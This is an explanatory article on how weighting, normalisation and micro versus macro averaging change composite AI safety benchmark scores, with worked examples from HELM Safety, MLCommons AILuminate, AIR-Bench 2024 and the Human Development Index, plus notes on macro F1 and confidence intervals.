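# How aggregation choices change composite AI safety scores

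## What a composite safety score is and how it is built

A composite AI safety score is one number or grade that evaluators compute from several measurements of how a language model responds to harmful requests. Test writers draft prompts about hate, weapons, self-harm and other dangers. A judge, usually another model, marks each response as safe or unsafe. Evaluators then combine thousands of these verdicts into a figure that a buyer or regulator can compare across models. The same verdicts can produce different rankings depending on how evaluators combine them.

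This example uses two invented models, A and B, and a test of 1,000 items. An item is one prompt and the model's scored response, and a category is a set of items about one kind of harm. The test has two categories, with 900 items about hate and 100 about weapons.

| Model | Hate (900 items) | Weapons (100 items) | All items pooled | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 unsafe (2%) | 10 unsafe (10%) | 2.8% | 6% |
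| B | 36 unsafe (4%) | 2 unsafe (2%) | 3.8% | 3% |

The percentages are violation rates, the share of responses that the judge marked unsafe, so lower is better. Model A has the lower rate when all 1,000 items are pooled, but when the two category rates for the same responses are averaged, B's rate is half of A's. Choosing between the columns means deciding whether the weapons category should count as much as the hate category, which more testing will not settle.

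### From one response to one number

Evaluators score responses at up to four levels before ranking models. They first give each item a verdict. They then combine the verdicts in each category into a category score, often a violation rate, and the category scores into a benchmark score. A benchmark is a published test with its own prompts and marking rules. Evaluators who use several benchmarks combine the benchmark scores into an overall score. Builders make four kinds of choice in this process.

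The first step is to decide which items belong together. Suppose the builders of the invented test split hate into five categories (race, religion, sex, disability and nationality), and each model keeps its old hate rate in all five. The average over the resulting six categories is 3.3% for A and 3.7% for B, so A leads again.

Normalisation means rescaling components to a common range, which is needed when one test yields a percentage and another a rating out of five. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), experts grade AI companies, and the institute converts an A to 4.0, a B to 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. Even this simple conversion assumes that the step from A to B is worth as much as the step from D to F.

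Builders must also assign each component a weight (equal weights are a choice like any other) and pick the function that combines the weighted parts. Most composites use a weighted mean:

S = Σ w_c × s_c

Here S is the overall score, and c stands for each component, whether a category or a whole benchmark. The model's normalised score on that component is s_c, and w_c is the nominal weight, which the builders assign. Σ means "add up over all components". The weights sum to 1, which keeps S within the range of the component scores. For model A, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 6%, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the two categories' shares of the items, give 2.8%. So pooling is also a weighted mean, with weights that depend on how many prompts each category contains.

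Some composites don't fit the formula. If the overall score is the worst category score, no fixed set of weights reproduces it, because all the weight goes to the category where a model does worst, and that category can differ between models. A geometric mean, which multiplies the components and takes a root, doesn't fit either.

### HELM Safety

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced its safety leaderboard in *HELM Safety* (2024), with 24 models. They objected that developers each reported a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of safety tests, so they ran every model on the same five existing benchmarks. The table shows the number of prompts they listed for each benchmark and two models' scores. The scores are for version 1.16.0 (October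 2025) and come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prompts listed in 2024 | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social stereotypes, in multiple-choice questions | 58,492 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Bluntly harmful requests | 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | Requests for help with harmful tasks | 321 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
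| AnthropicRedTeam | Attacks by people trying to elicit harm | 38,961 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests mixed with harmless ones that sound unsafe | 450 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mean | | | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, two judge models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at launch) rate each response, and the score is the mean of their ratings, so some aggregation happens even at the item level. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The overall score is the plain mean of the five, so every w_c in the formula is 1/5. For Grok-4 that is (0.94 + 0.92 + 0.40 + 0.96 + 0.97) / 5 = 0.838.

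Choices about which prompts to run and how to present them affect a composite score before any averaging starts. The leaderboard does not run everything in the 2024 list. In the item-level data from version 1.17.0, Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* has 995 prompts, where the launch post gave 38,961, and Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* has 400. According to the latter page, HELM gives HarmBench's requests to models directly, whereas the original evaluation wrapped them in 16 methods of attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues reran HarmBench on a smaller group of models with prompts modified by an automated attack, scores were 25.9 percent worse on average.

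XSTest groups two kinds of failure within a single benchmark. It pairs harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, with similar prompts that are unsafe, as Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* explains. A model can lose points for refusing the first kind or helping with the second, and one score covers both. By including XSTest, HELM's builders chose to count excessive caution in a safety score, though many people would classify it elsewhere.

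HELM has taken no new evaluations since 1 June 2026 under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so its leaderboard is now nearly fixed. It is still a good worked example because its scoring rule is simple and anyone can recompute the scores from the public responses of 81 models.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented a trial version of a safety benchmark with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. MLCommons is a consortium of industry and academic researchers previously known for measuring the speed of AI hardware and software. Vidgen and colleagues anonymised the 13 models they tested and warned readers not to use v0.5 to judge the safety of any system. Their description of how to build a composite is unusually clear because they name the levels of grading and then choose a function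 for each.

At the item level, a classifier named LlamaGuard marks each response as unsafe or not. Human annotators checked 660 of the responses it flagged and judged only 358 to be unsafe. At the category level, the violation rate, which is the percentage of responses marked unsafe, becomes one of five grades. A rate of 0.1% or less earns the best grade, "low risk", and the other four depend on how the rate compares with that of a reference model. Because of this step, called normalisation, the same violation rate can earn very different grades in different categories. The reference rate was 3.0% for sex-related crimes and 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons. A model with a violation rate of 1.5% in both categories would earn the second-best grade for sex-related crimes, at half the reference rate, and the worst grade for indiscriminate weapons, at five times the reference rate.

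At the top level, Vidgen and colleagues considered taking the most frequent or the best of the seven grades, but chose the worst to minimise the risk of overstating a model's safety.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version that followed, AILuminate v1.0. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, with 1,000 prompts each in the official, confidential set, and uses a panel of evaluator models instead of a single classifier. The overall score is also calculated differently, as the percentage of all responses, pooled across categories, that are unsafe. A score of 0.1% or less earns "Excellent". Higher scores are graded by their ratio to a reference score: "Very Good" up to half the reference, "Good" below 1.5 times, "Fair" below 3 times, and "Poor" at 3 times or more. The reference is the worse score of the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15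 billion parameters.

Pooling all responses and using the worst category grade can give very different results. For example, a model tested on 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories might give 60 unsafe responses on weapons and none elsewhere. Its violation rate would be 6% for weapons and 0.5% when pooled. Under the v0.5 rule, the weapons grade would determine the overall grade. Under the v1.0 rule, the overall grade would be based on the 0.5%, and the 6% would appear only in the separate weapons grade.

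Ghosh and colleagues say the single grade is meant to support yes-or-no decisions by people without technical training, such as whether to buy a system. They also point out a weakness in the grouping. An unsafe response counts against the prompt's category, even if the response contains a different kind of harm. For example, if a prompt about defamation elicits help with a financial crime, the failure still counts as defamation.

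### Composite indicators in economics

Economists and statisticians have built scores like this for decades, mostly to compare countries. Their term is composite indicator, meaning a single index that combines individual indicators based on an underlying model. A 2006 review counted more than 160 of them, on subjects from competitiveness to sustainability.

The best known is probably the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation with Benin as an example. Each indicator is first rescaled between a fixed minimum and maximum:

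index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The HDI puts life expectancy on a scale where 20 years is 0 and 85 years is 1, so Benin's 60.8 years become (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. Education has two indicators, expected years of schooling for children (0.578) and mean years of schooling among adults (0.213), and their arithmetic mean is 0.396. For income, UNDP takes logarithms before rescaling because it argues that each extra dollar adds less to what a person can do than the one before. Benin's income score is 0.550. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of 0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550, or 0.515.

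An ordinary average of the same three numbers would be 0.525. The geometric mean is lower because the results are uneven, with a weak score in education. The difference of 0.010 is about ten times the rise in the global HDI in 2025, which was just 0.001 according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

UNDP's index uses both kinds of mean, and UNDP gives its reason for using the arithmetic mean within education, so readers can dispute it. The arithmetic mean lets the two schooling indicators substitute for each other perfectly. UNDP thought this was right because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults and are now eager to get every child into school.

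Such habits of justification owe something to a long methodological literature. Its standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote together with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It lays out ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework that defines what the indicator is to measure.
2. Select the data for their quality and relevance.
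3. Fill in missing values, and estimate how reliable the filled-in values are.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another statistically.
5. Normalise them to make them comparable.
6. Weight and aggregate them in line with the framework, and decide whether a good result on one may make up for a bad result on another.
7. Test how robust the scores and ranks are to all these choices.
8. Go back to the underlying data to see what drives a good or bad result.
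9. Compare the composite with other published indicators.
10. Present the results clearly and accurately.

The score is calculated in steps five and six. Step seven includes sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the score under other defensible choices to see what changes. The OECD recommends documenting each phase as it ends. In its view, a composite indicator owes more to "the craftsmanship of the modeller" than to accepted scientific rules, and is justified by its fitness for purpose and its acceptance by peers. An unexplained choice is therefore more serious than in a field with a settled formula, because readers cannot work out the reason for themselves.

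### How a choice can be silent

Both running examples have published methods, and nobody is hiding the main formula in either. Choices can still go unnoticed or unexamined.

MLCommons does not disclose which models evaluate responses for AILuminate or how it combines their verdicts. Ghosh and colleagues give a fair reason: a developer who knew could use the same panel of models as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. They do disclose that the panel is designed to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, even though it then flags many safe ones. They argue that this affects grades much less than it otherwise would because the reference models' results have the same bias. Outsiders cannot test how combining the verdicts differently would change the grades.

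HELM Safety's composite score is the plain mean of five benchmark scores. Kaiyom and colleagues describe the normalisation and aggregation in a single sentence and give no reason for either. Anyone can reproduce the result, but readers can't tell whether Kaiyom and colleagues chose equal weights because they judged, for instance, that stereotyping in BBQ matters exactly as much as compliance with HarmBench's requests, or whether they never considered the weights.

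The choices that are hardest to spot are built into the dataset. For v0.5, MLCommons generated its prompts by inserting short sentence fragments into templates. Hate and child sexual exploitation each started from 100 fragments. But the hate templates also had a slot for the name of a protected group, and filling it with different groups multiplied the prompts, to 27,250 for hate against 2,050 for child sexual exploitation. Hate makes up 63% of the set. This doesn't affect the official overall grade, which is the worst category grade regardless of category size. But anyone who reports a pooled violation rate on the open prompts gives hate a weight of 0.63, probably without knowing it.

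## Macro and micro averaging: counting categories or counting prompts

The pooled rate that gives hate 63% of the weight in MLCommons v0.5 is a micro average. It averages over all items together, so large categories count for more. The usual alternative is a macro average, which averages the category scores and counts each category once, whatever its size. Suppose a test has k categories and N items in total, and category c has n_c items and a score of s_c. Then:

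micro = Σ (n_c / N) × s_c

macro = Σ (1 / k) × s_c

Both are weighted means of the same category scores, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference in weights:

micro − macro = Σ (n_c / N − 1 / k) × s_c

The bracket is a category's share of the prompts minus an equal share. It is positive for categories that are larger than average and negative for those that are smaller. The brackets add up to zero, because each set of weights sums to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every score changes nothing. If that constant is the macro average, the formula becomes:

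micro − macro = Cov(n_c, s_c) / (N / k)

Cov is the covariance of size and score, which is the average over categories of (size minus mean size) times (score minus mean score). N / k is the mean category size. When s_c is a violation rate, the micro average is higher than the macro average if a model tends to fail more in the larger categories. The two averages are equal if all categories are the same size, if all scores are equal, or if size and score are uncorrelated. Test builders control only the sizes. The other two conditions depend on the model, so they can hold for one model and not for another.

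A micro average gives each of the N responses a weight of 1/N. A macro average over k categories gives each response in category c a weight of 1/(k × n_c), where n_c is the number of responses in that category. A response in a small category therefore counts for more than one in a large category.

### The two averages on MLCommons v0.5

Vidgen and colleagues published both the size of each category and the reference model's violation rate in it.

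| Category | Prompts | Share of all prompts | Reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 2,050 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Hate | 27,250 | 63.2% | 1.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 2,290 | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Non-violent crimes | 2,530 | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Sex-related crimes | 2,050 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1,810 | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Violent crimes | 5,110 | 11.9% | 0.5% |

A macro average weights the seven categories equally, at 14.3% each. Their rates sum to 7.6%, so the macro average is 1.09%. Weighting the rates by the number of prompts in each category gives a micro average of 1.16%.

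Vidgen and colleagues also report an "overall" reference rate of 1.2%, without a formula. It is almost certainly a pooled figure, because the macro average would be only 1.14%, which rounds to 1.1%, even if every category rate were at the top of its rounding range. The reference in each category is the worst of three candidate models, so the seven rates may not all belong to one model. But no single candidate can have a higher macro average than the seven worst rates do, so one model's macro average couldn't round to 1.2% either.

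The two averages are close here only because the reference model's rate on hate, 1.3%, is near its average over all categories. If the rates for hate and sex-related crimes were swapped, the macro average would still be 1.09%, since it would average the same seven numbers, but the micro average would rise to 2.16%.

The same change in a model's behaviour also moves the two averages by different amounts. If the reference model's hate rate doubled to 2.6%, the micro average would rise by 0.82 percentage points and the macro average by 0.19. If its weapons rate doubled to 0.6%, the micro average would rise by 0.016 points and the macro average by 0.043. A developer who wanted to improve the micro average would therefore focus on reducing hate and could largely ignore weapons.

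The same category sizes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails on 1% of this test's hate prompts and 3% of the prompts in every other category, while model B fails on 2.5% of the hate prompts and 1% of the prompts in every other category.

| Model | Hate | Each of the other six | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 1.74% | 2.71% |
| B | 2.5% | 1% | 1.95% | 1.21% |

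A is safer by the micro average, but B's macro average is less than half of A's. If w is the weight on hate, A's overall rate is 3 − 2w and B's is 1 + 1.5w, which are equal at w = 4/7, or about 57%. Hate prompts make up 63% of the total, only slightly more than that. With 21,120 hate prompts instead of 27,250, and everything else unchanged, the models would tie on the micro average, and with fewer than 21,120, B would be safer by that measure too.

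### What counts as one item

Hate has 63% of the weight because its templates combined sentence fragments with the names of protected groups, not because anyone at MLCommons chose that figure. The violent crimes category grew in the same way, though less, because some of its templates had slots for terrorist groups and individual terrorists.

Each fragment describes a distinct hazard, so an evaluator could reasonably count fragments instead of prompts. There are 725 fragments, with 90 to 120 in each category and 100 in hate. Weighting by fragment would give hate 13.8% of the total weight and produce an overall reference rate of 1.06%, which is closer to the macro average than to the micro average. A rule that every item counts the same therefore has to define an item. The 27,250 hate prompts come from 100 fragments, many of them repeated with different group names. This repetition helps test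 whether a model treats the same remark differently depending on the group, but it doesn't determine how much weight the prompts should have.

The templates also affect comparisons between types of user. MLCommons wrote its prompts for typical, malicious and vulnerable users. For the typical user, every category has 720 prompts, so the micro and macro averages are the same. For the malicious user, hate makes up 26,530 of 36,960 prompts, or 72%. The vulnerable user's 1,090 prompts are all about suicide and self-harm. Comparing pooled rates for the three personas therefore means comparing an even mix of harms with a set that is mostly hate and another that is entirely self-harm. Vidgen and colleagues report that models gave more unsafe responses to malicious and vulnerable users than to typical ones, and that this held in most hazard categories. The mix of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain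 the whole difference.

### How v1.0 removed the gap

MLCommons hired outside suppliers to write new prompts for AILuminate v1.0. According to Ghosh and colleagues, one requirement was to spread the prompts evenly across hazards and personas, so the official set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. A practice set has the same size and design.

With equal category sizes, n_c / N and 1 / k are both 1/12 for every category. Every bracket in the gap formula is therefore zero, and the two averages are identical for any model. The overall score is still a pooled percentage, but it is also a macro average, so readers no longer need to know which one was used. Hate's weight in a pooled rate fell from 63% in v0.5 to 8.3% in v1.0, so a change in a model's pooled rate between the versions could come entirely from the new mix of prompts.

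With macro averaging, the benchmark's builders still choose the weights when they draw up the list of categories. Each of the 12 categories counts for 8.3% of the overall score. Specialised advice is a single category that covers elections, finance, health and law. If MLCommons had made those four separate categories with 1,000 prompts each, there would be 15 categories, advice would count for 27% of the score, and weapons would drop from 8.3% to 6.7%. Ghosh and colleagues sort the 12 categories into five physical hazards, five non-physical hazards and two "contextual" hazards (sexual content and specialised advice), which an organisation may leave out if they don't matter for its product. Leaving out both would raise the physical hazards from 42% of the score to 50%.

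Categories without any prompts have no weight under either average. The v0.5 taxonomy had 13 hazard categories, but only seven had tests, so the k in its macro average is 7. Such gaps are common. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three other safety benchmarks with its list of 45 kinds of risk, drawn from regulations and company policies. HarmBench, one of the five components of HELM Safety, covered 12 of the 45. SALAD-Bench, the broadest of the three, which merges eight earlier test sets, covered 32. An evaluator who macro-averages over HarmBench's categories gives each of them equal weight and gives the other 33 kinds of risk no weight.

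### Averages of averages: AIR-Bench 2024

Many taxonomies have categories inside categories. AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, uses a four-level taxonomy with 4 top-level categories, 16 groups, 45 kinds of risk, and 314 specific risks. Language models drafted prompts and people revised them to produce 5 to 10 good prompts for each specific risk. Zeng and colleagues then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that cite an authority to support the request, which brought the total to 5,694 prompts. A judge model scores each response 0 for helping, 1 for refusing, and 0.5 if it is ambiguous. The main measure is the refusal rate, the share of responses that score 1, so higher is safer.

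With a taxonomy like this, evaluators can take a macro average at any level, and the result depends on the level they choose. The Future of Life Institute lists overall and top-level scores for eight models from the October 2025 version of the leaderboard. GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.29, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.68 in the four top-level categories. The plain mean of those scores is 0.55, which matches the published average. The other seven models' published averages also match their plain means to within rounding.

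The four categories differ greatly in size. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which introduced the taxonomy, gives the counts in the table below. The last column shows the weight of one specific risk in the overall score if each top-level category counts for 25% and the risks within it count equally.

| Top-level category | Groups | Kinds of risk | Specific risks | Weight of one specific risk |
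|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 2 | 6 | 38 | 0.66% |
| Content safety | 5 | 17 | 79 | 0.32% |
| Societal | 5 | 14 | 52 | 0.48% |
| Legal and rights-related | 4 | 8 | 145 | 0.17% |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 | |

If all 314 risks counted equally, each would carry 0.32% of the total weight. Under an unweighted mean of the four category scores, a system or operational risk counts nearly four times as much as a legal or rights-related one.

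The legal and rights-related category is so large for much the same reason that hate is in MLCommons v0.5. The taxonomy's builders recorded each risk mentioned in the company and government policies they collected, but for privacy and discrimination they also combined every item on one list with every item on another. Combining ways of violating privacy with types of sensitive data gave 72 risks, and combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, from race to occupation, gave 60. These 132 combinations are 42% of the taxonomy. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* acknowledges that companies don't usually try to deal with each of the 72 privacy risks separately. The combinations were meant to make the taxonomy complete, and they are a sensible way to make sure that nobody forgets to test for, say, location data. They are much harder to defend as a basis for weights, and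 the plain mean of the four categories reduces their influence by limiting the whole legal and rights-related category to 25%.

Holding each model's four published category scores fixed and weighting them in proportion to the number of entries each category has at each level shows how much the choice of level matters.

| What counts equally | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
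| 4 top-level categories (as published) | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.550 |
| 16 groups | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.591 |
| 45 kinds of risk | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.584 |
| 314 specific risks | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.606 |

GPT-5 leads Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 2.5 points under the published rule. Under the other three rules, the gap is half a point or less and sometimes favours Claude. The category scores are rounded to two decimals, which is too coarse to show which model is ahead when the gap is that small. Most of GPT-5's lead comes from the system and operational category, where it scored 0.98 against Claude's 0.81. That category counts for 25% under the published rule and for 12% to 13% under the others. The other six models rank in the same order whether the weights follow the 4 categories or the 314 risks, so the close result at the top depends on the rule but doesn't suggest that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

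These figures are approximate, because a true average over 314 risks would need the score for each one. They also don't show how the leaderboard combines individual responses into the four category scores. If it took a plain mean at every level, each group's weight would be its category's share of the total multiplied by the group's share of the category. The two system and operational groups would then weigh 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5% each, while child harm, one of five groups under content safety, would weigh 1/4 × 1/5, or 5%. These weights would result from how many groups the taxonomy puts in each category, rather than from a direct choice.

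A micro average would avoid the choice of which level to average at, but it would depend on the number of prompts, and sources differ on that number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* lists 7,723 items for the leaderboard, about 2,000 more than the paper does, with no explanation of the difference. Unless the extra items are split among categories in the same proportions as the paper's items, they change the category weights in any pooled score.

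### Two formulas called macro F1

Macro averages also appear in figures on how well a safety classifier, such as LlamaGuard, tells safe responses from unsafe ones. The averaging here runs over the two labels, or classes, instead of over hazard categories. Precision for the unsafe class is the share of responses labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the classifier labels as unsafe. The safe class has its own precision and recall. F1 combines the two into one number for each class, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

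F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers who want one figure for all classes often report "macro F1". In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that this name covers two calculations, which they call averaged F1 and F1 of averages. Averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. F1 of averages applies the F1 formula once, to the mean precision and mean recall over all classes. Both are in use. For example, *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines macro F1 as F1 of averages.

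Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of their examples can be read as a safety classifier that flags almost everything, including all 100 unsafe responses and 10,000 of the 10,100 safe ones. Recall is 100% for the unsafe class and about 1% for the safe class, and precision is the reverse. F1 is about 0.02 in each class, so averaged F1 is also about 0.02. But mean precision and mean recall are both about 0.505, so F1 of averages is about 0.505. A paper could report either number as the classifier's macro F1.

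The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raised F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They also ran random-guess classifiers on 1,000 simulated data sets in which 5% of the items belonged to the rarer class. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.69 (1 would mean identical rankings). Safety data are often about as imbalanced as these data sets, since most responses from a modern model are safe.

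The gap is a more typical size in LlamaGuard's own results. Vidgen and colleagues had people check the 660 flagged responses and another 660 that LlamaGuard had not flagged. They found that 358 of the flagged responses and 88 of the unflagged ones were unsafe. LlamaGuard flagged only 4.8% of the full set of 560,170 responses, so the second column of figures below reweights the checked sample to match that share.

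| Measure | Checked sample | Reweighted to all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of correct labels) | 70% | 85% |
| Recall for the unsafe class | 80% | 17% |
| Averaged F1 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| F1 of averages | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Vidgen and colleagues report only the accuracy figures. (They print 85.6% for the second, though their inputs give 85.1%.) Accuracy is a micro average over responses, and it rises with reweighting because most responses are safe and LlamaGuard usually labels those correctly. But its estimated recall, the share of unsafe responses it catches, falls to about 17%, because even a modest miss rate among 533,125 unflagged responses produces many misses. The reweighted figures assume that the checked responses are typical of their flagged and unflagged groups. This is doubtful because the team deliberately spread the sample across models and hazards, so 17% is a rough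 estimate. The direction of the change is still a good reason to ask for recall on unsafe responses whenever someone quotes a classifier's accuracy.

The difference between the two F1 formulas grows from 0.02 to 0.04 in the same step. It matters most for classifiers whose errors are mostly in one direction, and safety classifiers are often designed to err this way, as the AILuminate panel is. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 because it doesn't reward lopsided errors, and ask researchers to at least say which formula they used.

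### Which average answers which question

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) explains micro and macro measures in terms of random draws. Accuracy, a micro measure, estimates the chance of a correct result on an item drawn at random from the data set. Macro recall, the unweighted mean of the recall for each class, estimates that chance when a class is drawn at random first, then an item from that class. The same interpretation applies to hazard categories. A micro average is the chance of an unsafe response to a prompt drawn at random from the whole test, and a macro average is that chance when a hazard category is drawn at random first, then a prompt from that category.

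Evaluators rarely say which of these they want. Opitz found that recent research competitions often gave weak reasons for their choice of measures. A typical reason was that the classes were "imbalanced", which describes the data but doesn't settle whether rare classes should get more weight than their share of it.

For a company deciding whether to deploy a model, the natural question is how often its users will get an unsafe response. A micro average answers it only if the test prompts have the same mix as the harmful requests that the company actually receives. Neither MLCommons test was built to have that property. Vidgen and colleagues say they lack reliable data on harms in real use, and Ghosh and colleagues say that privacy makes it almost impossible to use recorded conversations. A company with its own logs can do better than either average by replacing n_c / N with p_c, the share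 of its harmful requests that fall in category c:

expected rate = Σ p_c × s_c

Sometimes even a rough estimate of p_c is enough. To choose between models A and B above, the company only needs to know whether hate makes up more than 57% of the harmful requests it gets. The share might be higher than that on a large social platform and would almost certainly be lower for a coding assistant, so the companies running them could look at the same test results and rightly choose different models.

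A macro average is suited to checking whether a model is safe across a list of harms when nobody knows how common each one will be, or when every entry on the list is an obligation. A regulator with a list of prohibited uses is in roughly this position. Many easy prompts about one prohibited use shouldn't make up for failures on another, and in a macro average the number of prompts in a category doesn't affect its weight. However, this increases sampling error, because a small category's score is less certain but counts as much as a large one's. A macro average also requires a list whose entries deserve equal attention. For AIR-Bench, that means deciding whether the obligation is to the 4 headings, the 45 kinds of risk or the 314 specific ones. The regulations and policies behind the taxonomy don't settle this, because they are themselves written at different levels of detail.

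## Equal weights for categories with very different sample sizes

The sampling error that small categories add to a macro average can be calculated. Suppose category c has n_c independent prompts and a true violation rate of p_c. The measured rate varies from one sample of prompts to the next, with a variance of p_c(1 − p_c) / n_c. The macro average multiplies each rate by 1/k, which multiplies its variance by 1/k², and the variances of independent quantities add up. So:

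Var(macro) = (1 / k²) × Σ p_c(1 − p_c) / n_c

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives a formula for any set of weights, which replaces 1/k² with w_c² and adds terms for correlation between components. If the components are positively correlated, the simple formula understates the variance.

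Each term has its own n_c, so adding prompts to a large category doesn't reduce the error from a small one. In the first example, model A failed on 2% of 900 hate prompts and 10% of 100 weapons prompts. The standard error of its macro average is 1.52 percentage points, and the weapons category accounts for 98% of the variance. Another 900 hate prompts would lower the standard error to 1.51, while another 100 weapons prompts would lower it to 1.09.

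The same calculation shows that 1,000 prompts are too few to establish either ranking of A and B. B leads by 3.0 points on the macro average, with a standard error of 1.7, while A leads by 1.0 point on the micro average, with a standard error of 0.8. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so both intervals include zero.

Those intervals treat the two models' errors as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing models prompt by prompt. Models often struggle with the same prompts, and this comparison cancels out the error they share. According to Longjohn and colleagues, if two equally noisy scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is about 70% of what it would be if they were independent.

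### One response in HELM Safety

Because HELM Safety weights its five benchmarks equally, changing one response's rating from best to worst lowers the overall score by 1 / (5 × n), where n is the number of items in the benchmark containing that response. The table uses item counts from the released data for four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Largest effect of one response on the overall score |
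|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.0020 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.0005 |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.0004 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 995 | 0.0002 |

One response in SimpleSafetyTests counts as much as ten in the red-team set. The imbalance would be far greater if the leaderboard ran all 98,324 prompts that Kaiyom and colleagues listed in 2024, because SimpleSafetyTests would supply only 100 of them (0.1%) and still carry 20% of the weight.

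The effect of one response is often smaller than the table's maximum because the data behind AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* include ratings between 0 and 1. Such ratings also vary less than yes-or-no verdicts with the same mean, so the variance formula gives an upper limit. At that limit, with Grok-4's scores, SimpleSafetyTests contributes about half of the variance from these four benchmarks but has 5% of their items.

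The choice of 100 prompts adds sampling error only if the score is meant to describe performance beyond those prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and its only uncertainty comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs. Generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, so its error bars must also allow for which questions the test happens to include. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who uses a safety score to predict how a model will handle new requests needs generalised accuracy, with its wider error bars.

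### What zero failures in 100 prompts can rule out

When a model has no failures in a small category, its true failure rate is still uncertain. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 independent prompts is (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, so a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. With no failures in n prompts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which would be 0.3% for the 995 red-team items.

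The usual standard error misses this completely. Nobody knows the true rate, so evaluators put the measured rate p̂ into the formula:

SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

When p̂ is 0 or 1, the estimated variance is zero. A category with no failures then adds nothing to the estimated variance of a macro average, so the category with the fewest prompts can seem to add no uncertainty. This will happen often with safe models. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 prompts without a failure, and its 95% interval would then be a single point at zero.

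Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the usual confidence intervals on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so most were far from the extremes. The shortfall is larger for the very low failure rates typical of safety tests. They also warn against relying on the total size of a benchmark made up of small sub-tasks, because each sub-task needs enough data of its own.

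Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, which runs from 0 to 3.7% for zero failures in 100 prompts. The second is a Bayesian method that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and updates on the results. This gives a Beta distribution for the true rate, with an upper limit of 3.6% for the same data. The Bayesian method extends easily to a macro average. An evaluator draws one rate at random from each category's distribution, averages the draws, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the average varies. However, the starting assumption affects the estimates when failures are rare. It raises the central estimate for a category with no failures in 100 prompts to about 1%, so a model with that record in every category would get a macro average of about 1%.

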